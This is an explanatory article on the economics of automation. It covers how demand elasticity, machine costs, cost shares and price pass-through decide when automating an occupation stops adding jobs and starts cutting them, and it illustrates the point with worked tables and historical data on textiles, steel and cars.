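# When partial automation of an occupation stops adding jobs and starts cutting them, and whether the turn can be forecast

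## What it means for automation to flip from adding jobs to cutting them

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people used to do. It is usually partial, with machines taking over some of an occupation's tasks while people still do the rest. Partial automation has two opposing effects on employment. It reduces the number of workers needed to produce the same output. But it also makes output cheaper to produce, and if lower prices increase sales enough, the occupation can end up with more workers than before. The balance between these effects can change as automation advances, so an occupation can add jobs through decades of mechanisation and then lose them as machines take over more tasks.

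Automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. Of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, it has eliminated only the elevator operator, according to Bessen in *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*. Employment in the occupations that survive has varied widely. Automatic switching sharply reduced demand for telephone operators, which Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) attribute to the technology covering most of the job. But the number of bank tellers grew for years after cash machines arrived. Bessen (2017), who studied textiles, steel and cars in *Automation and Jobs*, found that US manufacturing employment rose with productivity for a century or more and then fell.

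A single product can also cut jobs in one occupation and add them in a related one. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites a count by the Planet Money podcast that the United States has lost 400,000 accounting clerks and gained 600,000 accountants since 1980, the first full year on sale for VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted about 1.6 million jobs for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2024.

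Office work as a whole rose and then fell. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) describes rapid growth in clerical and administrative jobs between 1940 and 1970. Since 1990, secretarial jobs and back-office jobs such as billing have shrunk by more than half as a share of US employment, while managers and business analysts have multiplied.

### Tasks, the automated share and the employment identity

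Economists who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A task is a unit of work specific to the occupation, such as reconciling a bank statement or answering a client's question about a bill. The standard list of tasks is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Version 30.2 has 18,796 occupation-task pairs across 923 occupations, or about twenty tasks per occupation.

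The automated share, *a*, is the fraction of an occupation's original work per unit of output that machines now do, measured by the time that work took before automation. If a set of monthly accounts once took a bookkeeper ten hours, and software now does the work that took four of those hours, *a* is 0.4. Automating one task out of twenty might therefore raise *a* by 0.01 or by 0.5, depending on how much of the day the task used to take.

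Everything that follows rests on an identity, a statement true by definition:

employment = output × labour per unit of output

If the remaining human tasks take as long as they did before, and nobody adds new ones, labour per unit of output falls to (1 − *a*) times its original level. Writing *L* for employment, *Y* for output and a subscript zero for the values before automation,

*L* / *L*₀ = (*Y* / *Y*₀) × (1 − *a*)

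Employment therefore exceeds its starting level only if output has grown by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − *a*). Output must more than double if half the work is automated, and grow more than tenfold if nine-tenths is. Each equal increase in *a* also requires a larger percentage rise in output to keep employment constant. When *a* rises from 0 to 0.1, labour per unit falls by a tenth, and an 11 percent rise in output makes up for it. When *a* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, labour per unit falls by half, so output has to double. At *a* = 1, no increase in output can restore employment, because no human work remains.

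Data on industrial robots illustrate the identity. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the field, reports an estimate for US industries from earlier work with Daron Acemoglu. In an industry that went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, value added rose by 12.5 percent and employment fell by 6.25 percent, relative to industries that did not make this change. Taking value added as a stand-in for output, labour per unit fell by about 17 percent. Output would have had to rise by 20 percent to keep employment level, but it rose by only 12.5 percent.

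Being an identity, the equation explains nothing by itself. For the causes, much of the literature uses a framework that Acemoglu and Restrepo developed, with three effects:

- The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines do tasks that people did. It lowers labour per unit of output.
- The productivity effect is the gain in demand for labour because production has become cheaper and output expands. Some of that gain goes to other occupations, since customers who save on one product can spend the money on another. The part that comes back to the automated occupation, because its own cheaper output sells in larger quantity, is the scale effect.
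- The new-task effect is the work that appears when technology gives people things to do that nobody did before. It can raise labour per unit of output again, or create a product that did not exist.

Displacement depends on how much work the machine takes over, while the productivity effect depends on how much money it saves. A machine that costs nearly as much as the worker it replaces takes over just as much work as a cheaper one but hardly lowers the product's price. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies, and they are the most likely to cut jobs from the start.

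New tasks make the historical cases harder to interpret. The mid-century boom in office work probably came partly from new work, and not only from a scale effect in which cheaper paperwork led to more paperwork. Deming and colleagues cite patent research by David Autor and others, which found that between 1940 and 1980 production workers were highly exposed to inventions that automated their tasks, whereas clerks were highly exposed to inventions that extended what they could do. The later decline in clerical jobs therefore need not mean that one continuous process of automation passed a turning point.

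### Crossover, break-even point and employment peak

People who ask when automation will "start cutting jobs" may mean one of three things. The first is the crossover, the point beyond which further automation lowers the occupation's employment instead of raising it. The second is the break-even point, which comes later, where employment falls below what it would have been with no automation. Between the two, each new step of automation cuts jobs, but the occupation is still larger than it would have been without automation. The third is the employment peak, the date at which headcount is highest.

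An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose an occupation starts with 100,000 workers and machines take over another fifth of the original work every ten years. Output grows as its price falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. The last three columns give employment in thousands under different conditions.

| Year | Automated share *a* | Output (start = 100) | Steady population | Customers up 15% a decade | Lasting slump after year 10 |
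|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 150 | 120 | 138 | 120 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 220 | 132 | 175 | 112 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 300 | 120 | 183 | 102 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 375 | 75 | 131 | 64 |

With a steady population, the crossover is at about *a* = 0.4, though the ten-year steps limit the precision of this estimate. The break-even point, where employment falls back to 100,000, is between 0.6 and 0.8. Employment peaks in year 20, when automation reaches the crossover, because nothing else in the example is changing.

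If the number of customers also grows by 15 percent a decade, and each buys as much as before at any given price, headcount rises until year 30, but the crossover does not move. Had automation stopped at 0.4, the occupation would have had 201,000 workers in year 30 instead of 183,000, so the third decade's automation eliminated 18,000 jobs while headcount was still growing. By year 40 the occupation has 131,000 workers, well above the 100,000 it began with. It is still past the break-even point, because without any automation, customer growth would have brought it to 175,000.

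Conversely, a slump can reduce the headcount while automation is still adding jobs. If a recession after year 10 permanently removes 15 percent of demand, the headcount peaks in year 10, when *a* is only 0.2. An observer in year 20 would see advancing machines and 8,000 fewer workers than in year 10, and might well blame the machines. But without the second decade's automation, the occupation would have had only 102,000 workers instead of 112,000.

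The crossover stays at the same point in both variants because population growth and the slump each change demand by the same proportion at every price. It would move if customers became more or less responsive to price.

Only the employment peak appears directly in official statistics, and researchers can confirm it only after a delay because a dip may be temporary. To find the crossover or the break-even point, they have to estimate what employment would have been with less automation. Deming and colleagues remove some of the distortion from overall growth by measuring each occupation as a share of all jobs, noting that the US population has grown by about 20 percent since 2000 and total hours worked by about 16 percent. But an occupation can lose share while gaining workers if others grow faster, and researchers can't tell from its share alone whether machines, imports or changing tastes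 caused the change.

### What AI exposure scores measure

For white-collar work, the most widely used numbers are AI exposure scores. The best known come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), in which human raters and GPT-4 judged each O\*NET task. A task counts as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. By this test, around 80 percent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could see at least half affected. The paper does not forecast adoption, and it states that exposure does not distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them.

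People have often read the scores as forecasts of job loss anyway. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a dashboard by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that spread across social media as a ranking of doomed occupations. Karpathy had built it over a weekend from a language model's rating of how digital each job is, and had to explain that it was not a serious forecast.

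An occupation's score can be far from its automated share, *a*. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a version that gives a task 1 if a general-purpose AI system could halve its time directly, 0 if it could not, and ½ if the saving would need extra software, integration or image understanding. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time. Suppose two occupations both score 0.5. In the first, half the working time goes to tasks that AI can speed up directly, and the remaining tasks score 0. If every firm adopted the system and it exactly halved the time for those directly affected tasks, labour per unit of output would fall by a quarter, so *a* would be 0.25. In the second, every task would need software that nobody has built yet, so *a* is zero today.

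Mouchel and colleagues say that their index "is not the share of an occupation that will be automated". They also found that the credit given to unbuilt software (the ½) determines whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark, and no data can settle what that credit should be.

Measuring exposure adds further uncertainty. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and their average exposure estimates differed by a factor of 3.6. It also cites work by Morgan Frank and others showing that scores from different research teams correlate weakly and sometimes negatively. The same work found that five scores combined explain about 30 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, which makes exposure useful for deciding which occupations to examine for possible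 job losses.

Even with better measurement, exposure scores could not predict the turning points, because they contain no information about output. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. A new tool lets each of them make ten, and the price falls. The firm needs only one worker if customers want no more calculators than before, but it needs to hire if they want more than ten times as many. The exposure score is the same in both cases. The crossover depends on how sales respond to the next price cut, while the break-even point depends on how they have responded to all the cuts so far. Forecasting when employment will peak also requires a schedule of adoption and a forecast of population, incomes and recessions.

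### Why the answer depends on the unit

A claim that automation has added or cut jobs should also specify whether it means jobs in a firm, an industry or the whole economy, because the same automation can raise employment in the firm, lower it in the industry and raise it in the economy. Firms that automate often grow by taking customers from firms that do not, so company data can show new hires even when the industry employs fewer people. Restrepo therefore warns against inferring economy-wide effects from comparisons between firms. Using four decades of data from several countries, Autor and Salomons (2018) found that automation reduces employment in the industry that automates, but that gains in the industries that buy its output, and in overall demand, more than offset the loss.

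Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that AI reduces demand for the occupations most exposed to it, but the firms that adopt it become more productive and hire more, so the overall effect on employment is modest. The added hiring does little for workers in the exposed occupations unless they can fill the new jobs.

An occupation can lose jobs to automation that happens mainly in another. Typesetters declined as graphic designers with computers took over their work. In US data, Bessen found that an average level of computer use in an occupation was associated with 1.7 percent faster employment growth a year. Occupations tended to grow more slowly when others in the same industry used computers, and the combined gain was 0.45 percent a year. These are associations, and something else may have made computer-using occupations grow,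 but they suggest that an occupation's own automated share is an incomplete guide to its employment.

Which evidence is relevant also depends on the choice of unit. Restrepo calls it a mistake to treat the demand elasticity (the percentage rise in quantity bought when price falls by one percent) as key to automation's effect on the whole economy. In his account, the elasticity determines how activity shifts between firms and industries, and those shifts have no clear implication for the economy-wide total. They can, however, determine whether a single occupation gains or loses jobs.

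## The condition for job growth when automation makes output cheaper

A small step of automation adds jobs to an occupation when sales grow by a larger percentage than labour per unit of output falls. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which sales grow for each 1 percent fall in price. The occupation therefore grows only if ε is above a threshold, which is the percentage by which labour per unit falls for each 1 percent fall in price. If a new machine cuts labour per unit by 2 percent and the price by 1 percent, ε must be above 2. Economists' models of automation differ mainly in where they set this threshold.

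### When workers simply become more productive

In the model that *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) applies to cloth, automation adds jobs only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than 1. Labour is the only cost, and a worker produces *A* yards an hour for an hourly wage *w*. Competition keeps the price at cost, so a yard sells for *w* / *A*. If customers buy *D* yards at that price, the industry needs *D* / *A* hours of labour.

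If *A* rises by 1 percent, labour per yard and the price both fall by 1 percent, and sales rise by ε percent. Employment therefore changes by ε − 1 percent. It rises if ε is above 1, falls if ε is below 1, and stays level if ε is exactly 1. If productivity doubles, the price halves. With an ε of 2, sales then quadruple and employment doubles. With an ε of 0.5, sales rise by only 41 percent and employment falls by 29 percent.

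The same rule follows from what customers spend. Since wages are the only cost, everything customers pay for cloth goes to wages. At a given wage, employment can rise only if total spending on cloth rises, and a lower price raises total spending only if ε is above 1.

The speed of automation does not change whether it adds or cuts jobs. Bessen argues that if demand is elastic enough, faster technical change creates jobs faster, contrary to the common view that rapid change destroys them. But the argument applies only to partial automation, because his model covers only machines that make workers more productive, not those that replace them completely.

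### When machines and labour are separate inputs

Producers usually have to pay for machines, and they can choose how many to use. The substitution elasticity, σ, is the percentage rise in the ratio of machines to labour when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. At σ = 0 producers always use the two in the same proportion, and when σ is high they replace workers as soon as machines get a little cheaper.

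Suppose machines account for a fifth of the cost of a product and their price falls by 1 percent while wages stay the same. The product becomes 0.2 percent cheaper, so sales rise by 0.2 × ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Labour per unit falls by 0.2 × σ percent as producers switch to machines, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour. Employment changes by the difference, 0.2 × (ε − σ) percent, so cheaper machines add jobs if ε is above σ.

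John Hicks and Joan Robinson independently derived this result in the early 1930s. It depends on whether ε exceeds σ, which is easy to confuse with whether either number exceeds 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), for instance, predicts growth for an occupation when demand is price-elastic and technology is a relatively poor substitute for labour. That combination is sufficient but not necessary, since an occupation with inelastic demand also gains jobs if ε = 0.9 and σ = 0.65. Elastic demand alone is not enough, and an occupation with ε = 1.5 and σ = 2 loses jobs. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) shows for AI that even when σ is low, human labour per unit of output falls as the technology improves, provided σ is above zero.

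In *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023) estimated σ for nine groups of US occupations. They worked out which tools each occupation used between 1984 and 2015, across 24 categories of equipment and software, and compared changes in equipment per worker with changes in the cost of that equipment relative to wages. They also estimated ε at 1.34.

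| Occupation group | Estimated σ | Change in employment when equipment becomes 1% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 0.65 | +0.04% |
| Mechanics and transport | 0.75 | +0.06% |
| Professionals and managers | 0.86 to 0.93 | +0.01% |
| Sales, machine operators, low-skill services | 1.32 to 1.41 | about 0 |
| Precision production | 2.06 | −0.04% |
| Administrative services | 2.18 | −0.02% |

These effects are small even with equipment becoming about 6 percent cheaper each year. They also cover one occupation at a time. When Caunedo and colleagues let workers move between occupations in a model of the whole economy, cheaper equipment shifted 2.9 percent of employment between groups over the period, close to the 3.0 percent in the data. When the model used the same σ for every occupation, cheaper equipment shifted only 0.5 percent.

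That comparison cannot show that σ matters more than demand, because the model assumes the same ε for every occupation and so rules out differences caused by demand. The value of 1.34 for ε is also uncertain. Burstein, Morales and Vogel obtained 1.78 with a similar method, and two other teams found values below 1. Administrative and precision production jobs lose from cheaper equipment at any of these values. Professionals and managers gain at 1.34 but would lose at 0.8.

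### How workers' mobility changes the result

If demand for an occupation falls, some of the adjustment comes through wages and some through people leaving. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, derive a formula for the wage part. It compares an occupation whose machines have improved with any other occupation:

log change in relative wage = [(σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1)] × log change in relative cost

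Cost here means the cost of producing a unit of the occupation's output, including machines and labour. The demand elasticity for that output is ψ, which corresponds to ε. The reallocation elasticity, κ, measures how easily workers change occupation. It ranges from 1, where workers are closely tied to the occupations they are good at, to infinity, where they are equally good at everything and wage gaps between occupations cannot arise.

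The numerator is the test of ε against σ. When an occupation's cost falls, customers' spending on its output changes in proportion to cost raised to the power 1 − ψ. At a given wage, labour's share of that spending is proportional to cost raised to the power σ − 1. Demand for labour is therefore proportional to cost raised to the power σ − ψ, so a fall in cost reduces it if σ is larger than ψ and raises it if ψ is larger. The denominator determines how much of the shift appears in wages. A higher κ means more workers leave a shrinking occupation, which limits the fall in pay for those who stay. A higher σ also limits it, because producers hire back more labour when wages drop.

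Carpena and Galle use 1.34 for ψ, and their values of σ for AI average 1.95. For workers over 46, they estimate κ at 2.9 for moves between similar occupations. If an occupation's cost then falls by 10 percent relative to another's, its relative wage falls by 1.7 percent. In the model, the log change in relative employment is κ times the log change in the relative wage, so relative employment falls by 4.7 percent. For workers under 33, they estimate κ at 4.7, which implies that the relative wage falls by 1.1 percent and relative employment by 5.2 percent. Greater mobility therefore makes the wage loss smaller and the employment loss larger, but it cannot turn either into a gain.

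No direct estimate of σ exists for language models, so Carpena and Galle assumed a range from 0.9 to 3. They placed each occupation within it using data on four million conversations with the language model Claude. They assigned a high σ to occupations where users mostly delegated whole tasks, and a low σ to those where users mostly worked alongside the model. Administrative services got 2.1 and scientific technicians 2.51. Real wages rose in every occupation, but least in these two.

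The technicians' score is striking because they had the lowest elasticity of substitution (σ) of any group, 0.65, for the equipment of 1984 to 2015. The elasticity evidently depends on the technology as well as the occupation, so estimates from past equipment may be a poor guide to AI. Because Carpena and Galle chose their range partly to fit early evidence of job losses in exposed occupations, their results cannot independently confirm those losses.

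The test of ε against σ is also limited to cases where existing machines become cheaper or better. Automation often means that a machine can do something only people could do before, and Restrepo points out that σ contains no information about this kind of change. A welding robot takes over welding completely, even if machines are hard to substitute for people in the factory as a whole. Working directly with the automated share, *a*, makes it easier to follow an occupation as machines take over one task after another.

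### An example in which demand never changes

In a hypothetical case, one occupation does all the work on a product. Machines take over a share *a* of the work and do it at *m* times the cost of the labour they replace. Each unit of output still requires every task, wages are fixed, price equals cost, and ε is constant.

If a unit originally cost 1, the remaining human work costs 1 − *a* and the machines cost *a* × *m*. The new price is the sum, which simplifies to 1 − *a*(1 − *m*). Sales change in proportion to this price raised to the power −ε, and labour per unit is 1 − *a*. Employment relative to its starting level is therefore

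*L* / *L*₀ = (1 − *a*) × [1 − *a*(1 − *m*)]^(−ε)

The table uses ε = 2 and *m* = 0.2, so customers respond strongly to price and machines do the work for a fifth of what people cost.

| Automated share *a* | Price (start = 100) | Sales (start = 100) | Employment (start = 100) | Hurdle for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 156 | 117 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 278 | 139 | 1.5 |
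| 0.75 | 40 | 625 | 156 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 1,276 | 128 | 3.5 |
| 0.9375 | 25 | 1,600 | 100 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 2,500 | 0 | none |

Employment grows until the share of work done by machines, *a*, reaches 0.75 (the crossover), when employment is 56 percent above its starting level. It then falls, returning to its starting level at *a* = 0.9375 (the break-even point) and reaching zero when no human work is left. Someone who watched this occupation while *a* rose from 0 to 0.7 would have seen only growth.

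Customers are equally responsive to price throughout, so the reversal comes entirely from the rising hurdle for job growth. The hurdle rises because the same step in *a* removes a growing percentage of the remaining labour. When *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.75, labour per unit halves and the price falls by a third. When it goes from 0.75 to 0.9, labour per unit falls by 60 percent but the price falls by only 30 percent. By then much of the price covers the cost of machines, which keeps it from falling below 20. Sales can therefore never grow more than 25-fold, while labour per unit can fall to zero. If demand became less responsive as prices fell, the reversal would come sooner, but it would happen anyway.

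The crossover is where ε equals the hurdle, which in this example is [1 − *a*(1 − *m*)] / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)]. Solving for *a* gives

*a*\* = [ε(1 − *m*) − 1] / [(1 − *m*)(ε − 1)], for ε above 1

If machines were free, *a*\* would be 1 and employment would keep growing as long as any human work remained, as in Bessen's cloth model. If machines are expensive, the formula can give zero or a negative number, which means automation cuts jobs from the start. Automation can add jobs only if ε exceeds 1 / (1 − *m*), which is 1.25 when machines cost a fifth as much as labour and 2 when they cost half as much. This is why the "so-so" technologies that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe can eliminate jobs even where demand is elastic.

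In practice, *m* is unlikely to stay constant. AI has fixed costs for each task, such as training or adapting a model, and these costs fall per unit as a firm produces more. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model of computer vision. It projects that the technology will reach 23 percent of firms by 2035 and that these firms will employ 60 percent of workers, so large employers adopt first. If growing sales lower the machine cost per unit, the crossover comes later.

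If each further task costs more to automate than the last, prices fall more slowly and automation starts cutting jobs earlier. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that, on a task with 500 classes, 1 percent more training raised the amount of labour a model could replace by 0.54 percent for small models but by only 0.11 percent for medium-sized ones. Firms would stop automating when the next task costs as much by machine as by hand. Just before that point, automation still removes work but hardly lowers the price, so automating the last worthwhile tasks always cuts jobs.

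### When the occupation is a small part of the product's cost

So far we have assumed that the occupation does all the human work on the product. Most occupations do only part of it, and employers want them for what they contribute to the whole, which economists call derived demand. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht 2026) gives the example of a restaurant, which wants waiters only because it needs someone to take orders and reassure customers. The condition for job growth is much harder to meet in such cases, because a large saving in one occupation's labour may hardly change what the customer pays.

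Suppose an occupation accounts for 20 percent of a product's cost, and software that costs nothing halves the labour it needs per unit. The product becomes 10 percent cheaper. If ε is 2, sales rise by 23 percent, but because each unit needs half the labour, the occupation's employment falls by 38 percent. Employment would hold steady only if the 10 percent price cut doubled sales, which would take an ε of about 6.6.

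At the same ε, the free software in this example would have doubled employment in an occupation that did all the work. Other occupations that work on the product do need more workers, 23 percent more, to produce the extra output, because their labour per unit has not changed.

A tool can therefore affect two people with the same job title differently. An accounting firm's services may consist mostly of accountants' time, so a tool that halves that time could make the services much cheaper. If accounting is 1 percent of a supermarket's costs, the same tool lowers grocery prices by half a percent at most, and no plausible increase in grocery sales would make up for halving the accounting work.

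The calculation assumes that each unit of the product still needs the same amount of the occupation's output. But a supermarket might respond to cheaper accounting by ordering more of it, such as weekly instead of monthly reports on every shop. The demand elasticity for the occupation's output combines this response with customers' response to a cheaper product. With a 20 percent cost share, it equals 0.2 times the product's ε plus 0.8 times the elasticity with which producers substitute this output for other inputs. If the product's ε is 2, the first term is only 0.4, so the substitution elasticity has to exceed 0.75 for the total to exceed 1.

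Caunedo and colleagues estimated their elasticity of 1.34 from substitution between the outputs of different occupations, not from how shoppers respond to the price of a finished product. Using a consumer demand elasticity in the employment formula will therefore overestimate the scale effect for a small occupation, unless employers also find new uses for its work.

### When prices do not fall as much as costs

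All these calculations assume that customers receive the full saving. Bessen, Caunedo and colleagues, and Carpena and Galle build this in by assuming competitive markets. Firms with little competition may keep part of the saving as profit. The part that reaches customers is called price pass-through.

A markup does not affect job growth if it stays the same in percentage terms. A firm that always charges 25 percent above cost will cut its price by 40 percent when its cost falls by 40 percent, and sales will grow just as they would under competition. If the markup widens, the price falls by a smaller percentage than cost, so sales grow less and employment is lower than it would have been with a constant markup.

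Suppose the firms in the worked example pass on only half of each saving. At *a* = 0.75, cost has fallen from 100 to 40 but the price only to 70. Sales have doubled instead of growing more than sixfold, and employment is 49 percent below its starting level instead of 56 percent above it. Automation no longer adds jobs at any stage. Firms would have to pass on more than 62.5 percent of the saving for even the first step to add jobs.

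Machine cost, cost share and pass-through all affect employment through *g*, the fraction of the original price that fully automating the occupation's work would remove. Automation adds jobs at first only if the demand elasticity, ε, exceeds 1 / *g*. In the original example, *g* was 0.8. If an occupation has a 20 percent cost share, machines cost a fifth as much as labour, and producers pass on half the saving, *g* is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08, and ε would have to exceed 12.5.

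Sales can also rise without a price cut. Bessen notes that new technology can increase demand by improving a product's quality, tailoring it to the customer or speeding up delivery. A firm that keeps its fee but returns a contract in an hour instead of a week may win more business, and this part of the scale effect would not show up in price data.

### When wages and customers take time to adjust

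An expanding occupation usually has to pay more to attract workers, which raises the product's price and holds back sales. Caunedo and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent higher wage brings only 0.3 percent more labour into an occupation. If wages were fixed, the employment changes they calculate would be roughly five or six times as large.

With that 0.3 and the cost of machines unchanged, employment in the worked example peaks at about 9 percent above its starting level instead of 56 percent, and wages at the peak are about a third higher than at the start. The crossover moves from *a* = 0.75 to about 0.83 because replacing a more expensive worker saves more money. Employment in an occupation could therefore rise only slightly for decades even though demand for its workers was growing strongly.

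Pay can be a misleading guide to employment. In the models above, a fall in demand for an occupation lowers both its relative wage and its employment. But *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent as their employment fell 32 percent, while inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent and their employment grew 175 percent. Both groups had done many routine tasks that computers could take over. Accounting clerks became more specialised, while inventory work became open to more people, so the supply of suitable workers changed along with the demand.

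McKay (2026) reports in *How much of your job will AI take over?* that wages rise on average in occupations where machines take over tasks, as some workers switch to jobs that make better use of their skills. A pay rise in such an occupation is therefore weak evidence that it is adding jobs.

Automation can cut jobs at first and add them later if customers need years to find new uses for the cheaper product. Suppose the automated share in the worked example jumps from 0 to 0.5 and the price immediately falls by 40 percent. If ε is only 0.5 at first, employment falls by 35 percent. When ε later reaches 2, employment is 39 percent above its starting level. Someone who measured only the first few years would wrongly conclude that the occupation had passed its crossover.

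The price cut may also come late. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes a "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates or falls while firms retrain staff and reorganise, and rises only afterwards. Until costs fall, competition cannot force prices down. Businesses also seem to respond weakly to the price of AI. Anthropic (2025), which develops Claude, found that among otherwise similar tasks, a 1 percent higher cost went with only 0.29 percent less use by its business customers. That might mean the substitution elasticity, σ, is still low. But the company called the analysis preliminary, and because the analysis compared different tasks at one time, it does not show how firms respond when a given task becomes cheaper. σ may also change as AI develops, so *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (2025) models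 it as varying over time.

Hiring and firing add another delay. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions and dismissing people is costly. AI ended up doing about a third of the work whatever the demand elasticity (ε), but unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an ε of 1.5, 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8. The rise was smaller at the higher elasticities because firms grew enough to place AI in new positions and keep the people they had. At the lowest elasticity, reduced hiring accounted for 60 percent of the jobs lost. In a real occupation, such losses would affect job seekers before they showed up in layoffs.

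## How demand becomes less responsive as prices fall

Buyers who respond strongly to the first price cuts may hardly respond to later ones. Demand elasticity, ε, then falls as the product gets cheaper, and automation can turn from adding jobs to cutting them even if the machines cost nothing. Bessen's *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* finds this pattern in up to two hundred years of data on US cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles.

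### Two centuries of cloth, steel and cars

Bessen measures output in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. He adds net imports and divides by the population to get consumption per person. He uses labour productivity, measured as output per hour worked by production workers, as a proxy for how cheap the product is relative to wages. The two had correlations of 0.98 in cloth and 0.88 in steel, but he had no comparable price series for cars.

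During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so making it took more than three times as much labour. In the twentieth century, output per hour grew faster than consumption, and employment fell. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Over the same years, the number in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

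A change in the pace of automation cannot explain the reversal. In cloth and steel, Bessen points out, productivity grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling. Nor did the industries turn together, as they might have if one event had hit all of manufacturing. Car employment peaked nearly a century after textile employment. What changed in each industry, on Bessen's estimates, was the response of demand:

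| | Cotton cloth | Steel | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the estimates | 1820–1995 | 1860–1982 | 1910–2007 |
| Productivity growth per year | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Early elasticity | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Late elasticity | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |

At an elasticity of 0.02, doubling productivity eliminates nearly half the jobs.

### Why later price cuts sell less

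Bessen's explanation goes back to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who observed in 1844 that people value the same good differently in different uses. If stone gets cheaper, builders use it in place of brick or wood, and towns pave roads with it. Something similar happened with cloth. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing. By the middle of the twentieth, most people had full closets, and extra cloth went into curtains and upholstery.

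In the model, buyers make a potential purchase if its value to them exceeds the price. At a high price they make only the most valuable purchases, so a price cut that brings in a few more can double sales. Once they are making most of the potential purchases, the same percentage cut in price increases sales by only a small percentage.

To estimate how quickly ε falls, Bessen assumes that the values are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If *p* is the price, *v* the median value and *s* the spread of the bell curve, then

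ε = φ(*x*) / (*s* × [1 − Φ(*x*)]), where *x* = ln(*p* / *v*) / *s*

Here 1 − Φ(*x*) is the share of potential purchases that buyers make, and φ(*x*), the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, determines how many more they would make if the price fell slightly. The table shows an example market with a spread of 1, where labour is the only cost and wages are fixed.

| Price (start = 100) | Share of potential purchases made | ε | Employment (start = 100) |
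|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2.4 | 100 |
| 35 | 16% | 1.5 | 277 |
| 17 | 38% | 1.0 | 331 |
| 13 | 50% | 0.8 | 321 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.3 | 199 |
| 1.6 | 98% | 0.05 | 81 |

Automation stops adding jobs and starts cutting them when buyers are making only about 38 percent of potential purchases, so further automation can reduce employment even when much demand is unmet. The turn is easy to miss because employment slips by just 3 percent as the share rises from 38 to 50 percent, while sales grow by almost a third. Employment falls back to its starting level, the break-even point, only when the share reaches about 97 percent.

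If machines cost money, automation adds jobs only while the elasticity of demand, ε, exceeds a threshold higher than 1, so job losses begin sooner than they would if machines were free. With a threshold of 1.5, they begin when purchases reach about 16 percent of their potential.

The crossover also depends on *s*, the spread in how much buyers value the product, which Bessen estimates at 1.29 for cloth, 0.77 for steel and 0.49 for motor vehicles. With labour as the only cost, the formula then places the crossover at about 24 percent of potential demand for cloth, 52 percent for steel and 70 percent for vehicles. When most buyers place a similar value on a product, sales rise sharply as the price falls past that value. This is why employment grew faster in car manufacturing than in cotton textiles, even though productivity grew more slowly.

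Bessen proves that ε also falls from above 1 to below 1 if values follow a normal, exponential or uniform distribution. But if they follow a Pareto distribution, which has a few very high values and many lower ones, ε stays constant until the price drops below the lowest value. Data are therefore needed to tell whether demand for a product becomes satiated gradually.

### How well the explanation holds up

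The curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption per person in each industry. To predict employment, Bessen multiplied the consumption given by the curves by population, corrected for imports and divided by output per worker. The predictions follow the long rise and fall in employment, missing mainly the Great Depression and the wartime surge in vehicle plants.

But Bessen fitted each curve to the whole period, including the decline it is supposed to explain. This is a much easier test than forecasting the decline from the growth years. Each curve has three adjustable numbers (the median value, the spread and the level at which demand is full), and many smooth curves can fit a series that climbs and then levels off. In a simpler version of the model, Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year and its square. The new predictions had correlations of 0.97 with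 the originals for cloth, 0.99 for steel and 0.75 for vehicles. Bessen ran this check to look for statistical bias, but its results also mean a close fit is weak evidence about the cause.

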